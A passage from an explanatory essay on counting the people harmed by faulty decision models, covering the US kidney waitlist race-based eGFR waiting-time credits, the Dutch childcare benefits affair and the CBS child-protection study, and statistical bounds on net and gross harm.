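The number of waiting-time credits grew as hospitals worked through their lists. The OPTN had processed 6,103 complete credits by July 2023. *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) lists 14,701 by the January deadline. These belonged to 14,503 registrations and only 13,528 patients, since a patient can register at more than one hospital and a registration can receive more than one credit. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit. The median gain was 1.7 years. HealthDay (2026) reports a total of 51,061 years, which makes the mean about 2.4 years. The mean is well above the median because a few people gained a great deal, with the longest credits at about 21 years.

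### Whom the recalculation misses

A hospital can't credit a patient without an old blood test, which is often hard to find. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed all 274 Black patients whom Northwestern Medicine in Chicago had to review. The hospital credited 109 of them and found no qualifying laboratory result for another 104. Of the rest, 26 had left the list, 26 already had a new kidney, and nine had died.

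Some of the 104 probably had a qualifying test at a clinic whose records the hospital could not see, and Obayemi and colleagues mention reports of health systems erasing old results that used the race term. Others may never have had a test in the right band. Some people first learn that they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis, so they have no earlier eGFR for the race term to distort. The hospital found every delayed patient among the 213 it could still help if none of the 104 had lost time, and 51% of them if all 104 had.

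Missing records are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that the share of candidates who received credit varied between hospitals. Jesse Schold, who led that research, suggested that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results. If so, re-scoring is more likely to detect harm to those patients than to patients with worse access.

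The count leaves out people who never reached the transplant list, because the policy covers only registered candidates. The race term could keep a patient from seeing a kidney specialist, and that patient may then have gone on to dialysis without anyone suggesting a transplant. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that "getting to that transplant list remains the challenge". Earlier studies cited by Obayemi and colleagues estimated that around 70,000 Black patients could benefit from the change of formula. That is more than three times the number credited, although not all of them would have lost waiting time.

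The count also leaves out people who died. The nine Northwestern patients died before the hospital had assessed them, and anyone who died before January 2023 was never on the list for review. The delay may have hurt these people most. Patients who already had a kidney are missing from the count too, but some of them will have spent extra years on dialysis.

A clerical error can also exclude someone. Hospitals assess only candidates listed as Black or African American in the OPTN's computer system, so a Black patient mistakenly recorded as white gets no review. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a proposal for hospitals to write down how they confirm a candidate's race and which sources they search for old tests.

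### One third of whom?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reported that fewer than one in three Black transplant candidates had received credit, which surprised Rohan Khazanchi, who led a national study of the policy. The denominator is all Black candidates, including those who never lost any time, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of the people harmed got nothing. The share also depends on which candidates are included.

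| Received credit | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14,503 registrations by January 2024 | 51,071 registrations of Black candidates on the list at some point between July 2022 and July 2024 | 28% |
| Listings in Schold's study | Listings of Black candidates over about a year | 32% |
| 21,119 candidates by June 2025 | 56,344 Black candidates in Khazanchi's study | 37% |
| 109 patients at Northwestern | 274 Black patients up for review | 40% |

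The 51,071 figure comes from Li (2024), *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, and covers a longer period than the credits do, so the 28% is too low. The 37% uses the numbers from Khazanchi's own study, so his "less than 1 of 3" must be based on a larger group. The 56,344 were active candidates, and the larger group may also include people whose listing was on hold.

None of these shares measures how many of the harmed people received credit, because that requires knowing how many candidates the race term had delayed, including those without records. The OPTN's committees considered making each hospital submit a full list of the Black candidates it had found eligible and ineligible. Poff explains that this would have required another round of public comment, and the committees did not want to delay the policy. They settled for a signed statement that the review was complete,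 which all 230 active programmes signed. A list of ineligible candidates, with reasons, would have shown which patients had no delay and which had no records.

### Did the credits lead to transplants?

Khazanchi and colleagues published their study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list and compared transplant rates before and after January 2023, using data from January 2022 to June 2025. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the rates before a policy and measures both the jump when it begins and any change in the trend afterward. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate for everyone else fell equally fast, so the decline doesn't indicate that the benefit was wearing off.

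Candidates of other races served as a check, because a sudden rise in donated kidneys, for example, should have raised their transplant rate as well. Their rate showed no significant jump. In *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) found a similar result after adjusting for differences such as age, diagnosis and time on dialysis. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for comparable candidates of other races.

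The jump probably did not happen all at once. Howell shows that the OPTN processed only 145 credits in January and February 2023, and most of that year's credits came after March, so a single step in January only approximates the real timing. The ban on race terms, which had begun less than six months earlier, was also changing who joined the list and when. Still, the two studies agree, and the credits are the most plausible explanation for most of the rise.

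They estimate the effect of the remedy. This differs from the number of people who did not get a kidney because of the race term, which could be much larger, since the credits came too late for many. It also differs from the number of credited patients who received a transplant, which was 7,484 by June 2025 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, because some of them would have had a transplant by then without the credit. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients, which is plausible, but their study did not measure it. Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in deaths on the waiting list after the policy began.

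### When places are scarce

In the invented lending example, approving one applicant took nothing from another, but a credit that brings one patient a kidney sooner makes somebody else wait longer, unless the kidney would otherwise have gone unused.

This makes it risky to re-score people one at a time. Suppose a hospital gives three kidneys to the three patients who have waited longest, and a faulty formula has taken two years of waiting time from each of four other patients. If the analyst corrects only one of those four records, that patient moves into the top three. Re-scoring each patient separately would therefore show that the fault deprived four people of a kidney, although only three kidneys were available. The analyst has to correct all the records together and run the whole queue again. The effects also carry over to later matches, because a patient who gets a kidney in March is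 no longer competing for one in April. Real kidney allocation also depends on factors such as blood type, so a full re-run would have to replay thousands of separate matches. The OPTN's credits avoid this difficulty because they measure lost time rather than lost kidneys, and lost time depends only on a patient's own records.

Re-running the queue also shows who gained from the fault. If the number of kidneys is fixed, a faulty formula changes who receives them but not how many people do, so the net number of lost transplants is zero, however many people the formula pushed back.

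The same problem can arise wherever staff or money is limited. In Allegheny County, the share of calls that workers investigated stayed at about 45% after the county adopted the tool, probably because the agency was already investigating as many cases as it could. Investigating one family needlessly may therefore have kept the agency from investigating another, and re-scoring the first family's case would not reveal that.

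The extra transplants that Black candidates received because of the kidney credits may have come entirely from other patients. In a commentary on Khazanchi's study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest that improving care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races", but the evidence is weaker than that. The study had about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. With a fixed supply of kidneys, 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for the others. The confidence interval for the others runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, which seems to rule out a fall that large. But the true gain for Black candidates could be as low as 3.5, which would have meant about 1.6 fewer for the others, and that is within the interval. (HCPLive prints the central estimate for the others as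 a rise of 0.6, but the middle of the interval is a fall of about 0.6, so it probably omitted a minus sign.)

Any such loss was harder to see because the total number of transplants was growing. Li reports that transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before July 2022 to 54,621 in the two years after, and both Black and white patients received more of them. But the share going to Black patients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, while the share going to white patients fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. If the shares had stayed the same, Black patients would have received about 980 fewer kidneys and white patients about 1,420 more. The credits explain only part of this shift, because the formula for new patients changed in the same period and white patients also made up a smaller share of those joining the list.

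Whether the patients who moved down were harmed depends on the baseline. They lost places compared with the 2022 list, but compared with a list that had never used the race term, most lost only a head start that the faulty formula had given them. The exceptions arise because the OPTN generously dates credits from the qualifying test, even if the patient would have joined the list later. If a Black patient would have joined a year after the test, the credit includes a year that the race term did not take away, and a patient who drops behind because of that year is worse off than under a list without the fault.

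## How can harm be counted when no single victim can be identified?

Re-scoring can show that a particular person was refused a loan because of a faulty model. But many of the harms that follow a wrong decision, such as losing a home, illness and divorce, also have other causes. If these harms are more common among people exposed to the fault than they would have been without it, the fault harmed some of those people, even though nobody can tell which ones. An analyst can estimate how many by comparing the exposed group with similar people who were not exposed.

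### Excess cases and the attributable fraction

Suppose a hospital's scheduling model wrongly drops 10,000 asthma patients from the list for annual check-ups, and 300 of them have an emergency admission in the following year. Among similar patients who kept their check-ups, 2% had an emergency admission. At that rate, 200 of the 10,000 would have had one anyway, so the fault accounts for about 100. The medical records don't show which of the 300 patients those were.

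In general, let N be the number of people exposed, p₁ their risk of the bad outcome, and p₀ the risk they would have had under the baseline. The number of bad outcomes observed is N × p₁ and the number expected is N × p₀, so

excess cases = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Dividing by the observed number gives the share of bad outcomes that the fault accounts for:

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

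Here RR is the risk ratio, p₁/p₀. For the asthma patients it is 1.5, so the attributable fraction is one third.

A fault can account for a large fraction of the bad outcomes among the people exposed to it while adding very few cases. If a fault doubles a risk of 1 in 10,000, it accounts for half of the bad outcomes among those exposed but adds only one case in a group of 10,000. A fault that raises a risk from 50% to 55% accounts for only 9% of the bad outcomes but adds 500 cases in a group of the same size.

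The second formula is useful when an organisation has no comparison group. If the hospital knew only that 300 patients had been admitted, it could take a risk ratio of 1.5 from published research on missed check-ups and get the same 100. It would be assuming that missed check-ups raise the risk for its own patients by the same proportion as for those in the research.

Excess cases measure net harm, because each patient the fault happened to keep out of hospital cancels out one it put there. The number also depends on how long the analyst follows people. If a missed check-up brings an admission forward from the second year to the first, it adds a case to the one-year total but none to the two-year total. The problem is worse with deaths, because everyone dies eventually. If the analyst waits long enough, the excess shrinks to zero, no matter how much the fault shortened people's lives.

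### What the subtraction assumes

Nobody can observe p₀, so the analyst uses the comparison group's rate instead. This works only if the exposed group would have had the same rate without the fault, and if the records capture bad outcomes equally well in both groups. If the hospital discovers its mistake and calls the 10,000 patients in for examination, it will find illnesses that go unnoticed in everyone else.

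The fault must not have changed the comparison group's outcomes either. On the transplant list, for example, a fault can move a kidney from one group to the other. If the groups are the same size, that kidney counts twice in the difference between them, because one group loses it and the other gains it.

Finally, there must be comparable people who were not exposed. If a model flags every applicant with an income below a certain level, there are no unflagged applicants with similar incomes to compare them with. Comparisons can still come from cases where staff did not follow the model, from random checks, or from a fault that began on an arbitrary date.

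### Matching, and comparing before with after

The simplest method is to compare people exposed to the model with everyone else. This comparison is misleading when the traits that led to exposure also raise the risk of the bad outcome, a problem statisticians call confounding. For example, a fraud model that is more likely to select people on low incomes for checks will pick out people who were already more likely to fall into debt.

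Matching removes the part of the bias that comes from recorded traits. The analyst pairs each exposed person with an unexposed one who has the same traits. With a dozen traits there may be no exact match, so most studies compress them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those traits would be exposed, and pair people whose scores are close. The two people in a pair can still look quite different, since a young single mother on a middling income and an older married woman on a low one may have the same score. This is acceptable as long as the two groups end up with the same mix of traits. Some analysts also set a limit, called a caliper, on how far apart two scores may be. This improves the pairs, but exposed people without a close enough partner drop out of the estimate.

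The traits used for matching have to date from before the exposure. If an agency wrongly takes €20,000 from a family and the analyst matches on the family's income and debts from a year later, the comparison group will be families who became equally poor in some other way, and the estimate will leave out much of the harm.

Another method uses each group's own past. It measures how much the rate changed among the exposed and subtracts the change in the comparison group:

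effect = (after − before, exposed) − (after − before, comparison)

This difference in differences removes any constant gap between the groups and any change that affected both. It assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the fault. The research on kidney credits used candidates of other races in much the same way.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2005, the Dutch tax authority paid out the benefit that helps working parents with childcare costs, and checked the claims. It wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Under its "all or nothing" approach, it could demand back a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

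Case files can show how much money the authority wrongly demanded from a family, but they are much less useful for finding out what happened to the family afterwards. In 2021 the press and parliament began to ask whether parents had also lost their children because of the debts, and the justice inspectorate asked Statistics Netherlands (CBS) to investigate. CBS published its findings in *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study of child protection orders. A judge imposes such an order when a child's safety or development is at risk, and it either limits the parents' authority or transfers it to a guardian.

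CBS started with more than 25,000 people whom the government had recognised as wronged by July 2022. It needed to know when the wrong began, but only about 7,500 of them had been through the full file review that supplied a date. Its child protection data ran from 2011 to 2021, so to have one year before the wrong and three years after it, CBS restricted the study to the 4,885 people wronged between 2012 and 2018. It then left out about 16% who had received no childcare benefit in that year or the five years before, because it could not build a good comparison group for them, which left 4,100 people.

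These families differed greatly from the 1.26 million other benefit recipients in the data, even before the authority wronged them.

| Trait in the period before | Wronged | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Single-parent household | 48% | 14% |
| Income in the lowest fifth | 44% | 11% |
| First child before the age of 25 | 53% | 12% |
| Someone in the household behind on health insurance | 26% | 2% |
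| Someone in the household suspected of a crime | 18% | 5% |
| Applicant and both parents born in the Netherlands | 29% | 78% |

Most of these traits are also associated with a higher risk of a child protection order. CBS therefore matched each of the 4,100 with one other recipient who had the same country of origin, number of children and year of selection. Among the recipients who met these criteria, CBS chose the one with the nearest propensity score, calculated from ten traits including income, education, household type and use of mental health care.

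### Three answers from the same families

In the three years after the wrong, about 4% of the wronged families had at least one child under an order, as did about 4% of the matched families and about 1% of all other recipients. In the year before the wrong, the rate was 2.6% among the wronged families and 2.7% among their matches, based on the coefficients that CBS published.

| Source of p₀ | p₀ | Excess families among the 4,100 | Attributable fraction |
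|---|---|---|---|
| All other recipients | 1% | 123 | 75% |
| The same families a year earlier | 2.6% | 57 | 35% |
| Matched families | 4% | 0 | 0% |

The figure of 123 mixes the effect of the affair with that of poverty, single parenthood and everything else that set these families apart. The 57 is an artefact of comparing a one-year rate with a three-year rate, since more families will have an order at some point in three years than in one. The matched families' rate rose by almost the same amount, and after CBS subtracted that rise, only 0.1 percentage points remained.

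The matched estimate is clearly the best of the three. CBS did not match on earlier child protection orders, yet the two groups had almost the same rate of orders in the year before. If the matching had missed an important difference between the families, it would probably have shown up there. The check can't detect a hidden difference that began to matter only later, though, and groups that are similar overall can still differ within subgroups. For example, 3.8% of the wronged single-parent families had an order in the year before, against 4.8% of the matched ones, though that gap may be chance because so many coefficients were tested.

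### What the null result leaves open

An estimate of zero still has a margin of error. With 4,100 families in each group and a rate of 4% in both, the 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 4,100) ≈ 0.0085

or about 0.85 percentage points. The data therefore fit anything from 35 fewer families with an order to 35 more. If the result also holds for the other families on the list, the upper end comes to some 210 among 25,000. About 1,000 of the 25,000 would have had an order within three years, so the null result is compatible with the affair having caused one in five of them.

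CBS's difference-in-differences estimate has a wider margin of error, about 1.2 percentage points, or some 290 families in 25,000. The true margin is probably narrower, because the calculation treats a family's records before and after as unrelated, when orders often continue from one year into the next.

A real effect as large as the 0.85-point margin would have had only an even chance of being statistically significant. CBS could have raised that chance by using more of its 1.26 million other recipients. It tried matching several to each family but settled on one, because one-to-one matching found a suitable match for every family and left no significant differences in the traits. Ten equally good matches per family would have cut the margin to about 0.6 points.

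Including more wronged families would also narrow the margin, but only to a limited extent. BOinK, an association of childcare parents, reports in *Samenvatting 16e voortgangsrapportage*, its summary of a government progress report, that about 33,100 parents had been recognised as wronged by around the end of 2023. Even if CBS could date and match all of them one to one, a margin of roughly 100 families would remain.

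CBS also had no data on how much money the authority had demanded, so even a larger sample would have counted a family that owed €1,500 the same as one that owed €50,000. An average can also hide serious harm to a minority of families. CBS looked separately at low-income families, single parents and people with a migration background, and found no significant effect specific to any of them, but the margin for such a difference was around 2 points.

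The dates are also approximate. They mark the first wrongful correction in the tax authority's system, but a family's troubles may have begun when the letter arrived, or years later when the authority collected the money. CBS left out the year of the correction for this reason. Where collection started much later, some of the three years counted as "after" came before it, which pulls the estimated difference towards zero. The study excludes orders imposed more than three years after the correction.

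The comparison group may also contain some wronged families. CBS removed everyone on the July 2022 list, but the government later recognised thousands more. These were a tiny share of all recipients but probably a larger share of the matched group, because CBS chose families who resembled the wronged ones. If one in ten matched families had been wronged, the comparison would understate any effect by about a tenth, which is too little to reduce a large effect to zero.

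### The correction

The summary of the original report was headed "Being wronged does not increase the chance of child protection orders". On January 30, 2023, CBS changed this to say that it had found no evidence that being wronged had led to more orders on average. It made similar changes to two headings in its news release, whose title had stated that the affair had not increased the chance of an order. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate that had commissioned the study, lists the old and new wordings in its *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (2023). The inspectorate had also written that CBS's analyses showed no increase in the chance, and it adopted the new wording.

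The old headings presented a failure to find an effect as a finding that there was none. They also left out "on average", although the report said the affair might have led to orders in individual families. The new wording is right, but only the headings were corrected. The report's conclusions still said that, on average, the wrong had not led to extra orders, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

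By then the stronger version had reached parliament. In a letter of November 30, 2022, the Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2022), who is responsible for child protection, repeated that the affair had not raised the chance of an order. He also pointed out that as more parents were recognised as wronged, the number of their children removed from home had risen in proportion, from 1,675 out of 59,805 children to 2,090 out of 68,165. This has no bearing on the cause, because the number would grow in proportion to the number of children whether the affair had led to half of the removals or to none. The same minister, Weerwind (2023), passed on the correction in *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, a short letter of February 3.

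### Evidence from families and case files

The independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, came to a very different conclusion in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). It held formal conversations with 35 children and 64 parents, and analysed case files. It concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the affair had damaged the home so badly that a child was eventually removed. Sudden debts led to stress, lost jobs and conflict between partners, often in families that had been stable or had kept their problems under control. The committee thought the removals would probably not have happened if somebody had dealt with the effects of the affair earlier.

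Interviews can trace such a sequence of events, which CBS's registers could not, but they can't show how many families with similar problems would have lost a child without the affair. The matched group also included families who had no order beforehand and got one later, for reasons unconnected with wrongful demands.

Both findings can be correct, but they conflict if we extend the committee's conclusion to all wronged families and equate orders with removals. About 164 of the 4,100 families had an order in the three years. If the affair had caused half of these, about 82 of the matched families, or 2%, should have had one. Their actual rate was about 4%, and the two-point gap is well outside the margin of error. So either the families the committee met were unusually hard hit, or the matched families had some extra risk that CBS could not see, or the affair mainly affected something that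 CBS did not measure.

The last explanation deserves some weight, because the committee studied removals from home, while CBS counted protection orders of every kind. Some parents agree to a "voluntary" removal after officials warn them that a judge will otherwise order one, and these removals can happen without a protection order. If the affair mainly led to such removals, CBS would have missed them. Most orders also leave the child at home, so a rise in removals alone could be hard to detect in the total.

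Court files do not settle the matter either. *De weging van schulden bij uithuisplaatsingen*, a study by the Dutch judiciary (de Rechtspraak), examined rulings on 397 children. Advocatie (2025), a Dutch legal news site, reported that money problems were never the only reason for a removal and that other reasons were more prominent. But excess cases include every removal that would not have happened without the affair, even if debt was only one of several causes. A judge might cite a mother's depression without knowing that a wrongful demand for €40,000 had caused it. The researchers acknowledged that the files could not show which problem came first.

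The total number of removals is not a count of harm either. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen gives two figures for the children of wronged parents. CBS estimated 2,090 removals between January 2015 and June 2022, based on children who had both a protection order and residential care. The justice ministry counted 3,532 children for whom a judge had authorised a removal. Both figures leave out voluntary removals, and the committee suspected that the number connected with the affair was much larger. The figures correspond to N × p₁, the observed cases, without subtracting removals that would have happened anyway. The ministry's list also lacks removal dates, so some of these children may have been removed before the tax authority wronged their parents.

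### Attempts at a second study

CBS's *Haalbaarheidsstudie toeslagenaffaire onderzoek* (2023) is a plan for a follow-up to test whether the agency could measure effects on finances, housing, care, family life and work. CBS would again match wronged parents with others and check the quality of the match before looking at any outcomes. If data became available, it would also take account of how much money the authority had demanded. The purpose was only to find out what was feasible, and CBS decided in advance not to publish the provisional results.

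CBS published its conclusions in March 2024 and recommended that any study of the affair's effects use a comparison group. Later that year it refused to give the Hamer committee figures on the characteristics of wronged families with and without a removal. It said it could not put together a suitable comparison group because it had no complete data on removals in other families and no reliable date for when the wrong began (reproduced in Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht*, 2025).

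The committee complained that the refusal left several of its questions unanswered. CBS had a good reason to be careful, since a bare table of poor families and removed children would invite the same mistake as the crude count of 123. Its second reason, given in January 2025, was that no data existed from which it could derive a reliable starting date. That also casts doubt on CBS's own study, which in 2022 had used the dates from the file reviews as the best available indication. If those dates were often wrong, the study partly mixed up the years before and after the starting date, and its null result is weaker than the margin of 0.85 points suggests.

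### The recovery regime and the risk model

The CBS study measures the effect of the whole system by which the tax authority stopped benefits and demanded money back, and the risk model was only one part of that system. The model scored applicants to help the authority decide whom to check. It gave people on lower incomes higher risk scores, and from January 2014 until early 2019 it also used health insurance arrears. Other wrongs came from officials' decisions. Officials investigated parents in groups, assuming that most of them were cheating. Until mid-2016 they could stop a benefit before assessing the evidence. They also refused affordable repayment plans to parents whom they accused of intent or gross negligence.

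Some wronged families may have come under suspicion without the model's involvement. The model will also have flagged families who passed the check and kept their benefit, and they would not be among the 4,100. Even if CBS had found 100 excess orders, it could not have attributed them to the model. The all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined some families over a missing signature even if the model had been perfect. Under milder recovery rules, a bad model might have put many parents through little more than an unnecessary check.

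To isolate the model's effect, an analyst would have to compare applicants the model selected for a check with similar applicants it did not select, under the same recovery rules. If the authority checked everyone above a certain score, the best comparison would be between people just above and just below that score, who differ in little except the check. The analyst would need the original scores and a record of who was checked, neither of which is included in a list of parents whom the government later recognised as wronged.

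## Can a small average effect hide a large number of harmed people?

Excess cases measure only net harm. Gross harm, the number of people made worse off, can be several times larger, and even a perfect randomised trial can't determine the exact number.

Suppose a city uses a model to choose which tenants to offer free debt advice, and a fault makes it choose the wrong ones. The faulty model handles 100,000 tenants. In a large trial that randomly assigns tenants to the faulty or the corrected model, 12% fall behind on rent within a year under the faulty model and 10% under the corrected one. The fault therefore added 2,000 cases. But each tenant in the trial gets only one model, so two very different populations could have produced these results.

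| Tenants who would | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall behind under either model | 10,000 | 0 |
| Fall behind only under the faulty model (harmed) | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Fall behind only under the corrected model (helped) | 0 | 10,000 |
| Keep up under either model | 88,000 | 78,000 |

In both columns, 12,000 tenants fall behind under the faulty model and 10,000 under the corrected one.

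The limits follow from a little algebra. Let h be the share of tenants harmed, b the share helped, and a the share who fall behind either way. With p₁ and p₀ as the risks with and without the fault, a + h = p₁ and a + b = p₀, so h − b = p₁ − p₀. The trial fixes the difference between h and b but neither of them separately. Since b can't be negative, h is at least p₁ − p₀. Every harmed tenant fell behind with the fault, so h is at most p₁, and every harmed tenant would have kept up without it, so h is also at most 1 − p₀. Together,

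max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

which gives 2,000 to 12,000 tenants. A larger trial would measure the two risks more precisely, but it would not bring the limits closer together. If both risks were 12%, the average effect would be zero and the fault could still have harmed anywhere from nobody to 12,000 people.

Re-scoring avoids this problem for results a program can compute, but not for others, such as whether a tenant would have paid the rent. In the earlier lending example, the totals of 30,000 and 26,000 refusals alone would allow anywhere from 4,000 to 30,000 wrongful refusals. Re-scoring found 7,000 by computing both results for each applicant.

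### Splitting the population

Suppose the city now looks at age and finds that the corrected model offers the advice to the half of tenants who are over 45, while the faulty model offers it to the younger half.

| Tenants | Risk, corrected model | Risk, faulty model | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 over 45 | 2% | 20% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 aged 45 or under | 18% | 4% | 0 | 2,000 |
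| All | 10% | 12% | 9,000 | 12,000 |

The lower limit rises from 2,000 to 9,000 because the younger tenants' gains no longer cancel the older tenants' losses. The upper limit does not change, because the fault could still have harmed all 12,000 tenants who fell behind. It would fall only if some group were likely to fall behind under either model. For example, if 1,000 tenants had a 90% risk under the corrected model and a 95% risk under the faulty one, 950 of them would fall behind under the faulty model, but the fault could have harmed at most 100.

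Further splits can narrow the limits, but *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) proved that four groups are enough to reach the narrowest limits the recorded traits allow. The analyst sorts people by whether the fault raises or lowers their risk, and by whether their risks under the two models add up to more than 100%. Finer splits never widen the true limits, but they can make the estimated ones too narrow. If the city split its trial into groups of 200, with 100 tenants under each model, and the fault had no effect on a 10% risk, chance differences alone would put the lower limit at about 1,700 in 100,000 instead of zero. Liang and Wu therefore use one set of data to form the groups and another to estimate the risks.

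### Kallus's bounds

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the limits for any set of recorded traits. Write p₁(x) and p₀(x) for the two risks among people with traits x. Then

average of max(0, p₁(x) − p₀(x)) ≤ share harmed ≤ average of min(p₁(x), 1 − p₀(x))

where both averages run over everyone exposed. These bounds are sharp: for every number between them, some population would have produced exactly the same data, so no cleverer analysis can narrow them without a further assumption. They meet at a single number only if, for practically every type of person, the outcome is certain either with the fault or without it.

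The analyst needs each person's traits from before the exposure, which model handled them, and what happened to them. A randomised trial is the best source. Without one, unrecorded traits must not confound the comparison, and every type of person must have had some chance of escaping exposure. Many software faults violate the last condition because they reach every user at once.

To estimate the bounds, Kallus divides the data into, say, five parts. An algorithm uses four of them to learn each type of person's chance of exposure, their risk with and without the fault, and whether the fault raises that risk. Kallus then applies these predictions to the fifth part and corrects them with the outcomes recorded there. The process is repeated with each part held out in turn, and the average over all the people gives the estimate and its margin of error. If the algorithm misjudges which types of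 people the fault hurts, the interval will be wider than necessary, but in a trial with known chances of exposure it will still be valid apart from sampling error.

Kallus tried this on a French experiment that compared standard support for unemployed people with counselling from a public or a private provider. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The lower limit on the share harmed by that change was zero when the analysis left out personal traits, but above zero when it included them, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who stayed unemployed with public counselling would therefore have found work with the private provider. But including the traits narrowed the interval only a little, and the method doesn't show which people were harmed.

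### From a count to a single case

The same uncertainty affects the probability of causation, the chance that an exposed person with a bad outcome would have escaped it under the baseline. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive limits for it. If exposure was random, or as good as random, they are the limits on the share harmed, divided by p₁:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

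The lower limit is the attributable fraction, or zero if that is negative. For a tenant who fell behind, the probability that the fault caused the arrears is between 17% and 100%. Once the city looks at age, the range becomes 90% to 100% for a tenant over 45 and 0% to 100% for a younger one. A court would ask roughly whether the fault probably caused the arrears. An older tenant's claim that it did looks weak if nobody has checked the ages, but very strong once somebody has.

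Tian and Pearl also show that a trial can reveal more when an analyst combines it with records of people who made their own choices. In their invented example, a trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 people with a drug and 14 without it, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The deaths among those who avoided it account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100%. Real data will seldom give such a clean answer, but an analyst could use the same method for a chatbot that some people chose to use, given a trial on the same population that measured how people fare without it.

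### If the fault helped nobody

The interval shrinks to a point if we also assume monotonicity, which means that the fault never turned a bad outcome into a good one. Then b is zero, gross harm equals net harm, and, with random exposure, the probability of causation equals the attributable fraction. In the city, the fault helped at least 7,000 younger tenants, so assuming monotonicity would give badly wrong estimates of 2,000 harmed tenants and a one-in-six probability of causation.

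Source code can support the monotonicity assumption, that the error helped no one, in a way medical knowledge rarely can. Wells Fargo's mortgage tool overestimated attorneys' fees, which could presumably make a borrower fail the test but never pass it. Equifax's error probably moved scores in both directions, so the assumption would be a poor one there. An analyst who can re-score past cases can check whether the faulty model gave anyone a better result.

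An error that only worsens results can still improve some people's lives. A wrongful refusal may save a borrower from a loan he could not have repaid, and a missed screening can spare a woman treatment for a harmless cancer. If places are scarce, a fault that pushes one person down the list moves another up. The assumption that an error helps no one is more plausible for the Dutch benefits affair, where the wronged families and the families matched to them had child protection orders at the same rate. Leaving sampling error aside, the affair could have led to orders in as many as 164 families only if it had also prevented orders in 164 others. It is hard to see how a wrongful demand for money would prevent an order.

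Tian and Pearl offer a partial test of monotonicity, the assumption that the exposure helps nobody, for cases where some people were exposed and others weren't. If the assumption holds, the actual rate of bad outcomes must lie between the rate if nobody were exposed and the rate if everybody were. A rate outside that range refutes the assumption, but a rate inside it does little to confirm it. A simpler sign that the assumption may be false is a group whose risk fell, like the city's younger tenants.

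Analysts can also make the assumption separately for each group. The city could reasonably assume that no older tenant benefited from losing the advice and that no younger tenant was harmed by gaining it. Gross harm would then be exactly 9,000, which is 4.5 times the figure the city would get by assuming that the fault helped nobody.

### Harm that comes sooner

Assuming monotonicity still leaves open how to count people who would have had the bad outcome anyway, but later. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, separate excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part. Every excess case is also etiologic, but an illness that the exposure only brings forward within the study period is etiologic but not excess.

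Their example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, there would have been 18 cases. Perhaps the radiation caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or perhaps it made leukaemia appear five years early in everyone who was going to get it, so that the six cases from the last five years would otherwise have appeared after the study ended. The radiation harmed six people on the first account and all 24 on the second, but a perfect comparison group would show 18 cases under either account. Choosing between them requires knowing how radiation causes leukaemia, which a larger study would not reveal.

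The city has the same problem. Even if the fault had helped nobody and so added exactly 2,000 cases, it might have made some of the other 10,000 tenants fall behind in March instead of October. Counting them all as harmed would treat a one-day difference in timing the same as a ten-month difference. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time lost, such as the average reduction in years of healthy life, which researchers can estimate with a good comparison group. For a mortgage fault, that could be the number of months borrowers lost in their homes. When it matters only whether something happened by a certain date, they consider excess cases the right measure.

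### Should outcomes that nobody can observe count?

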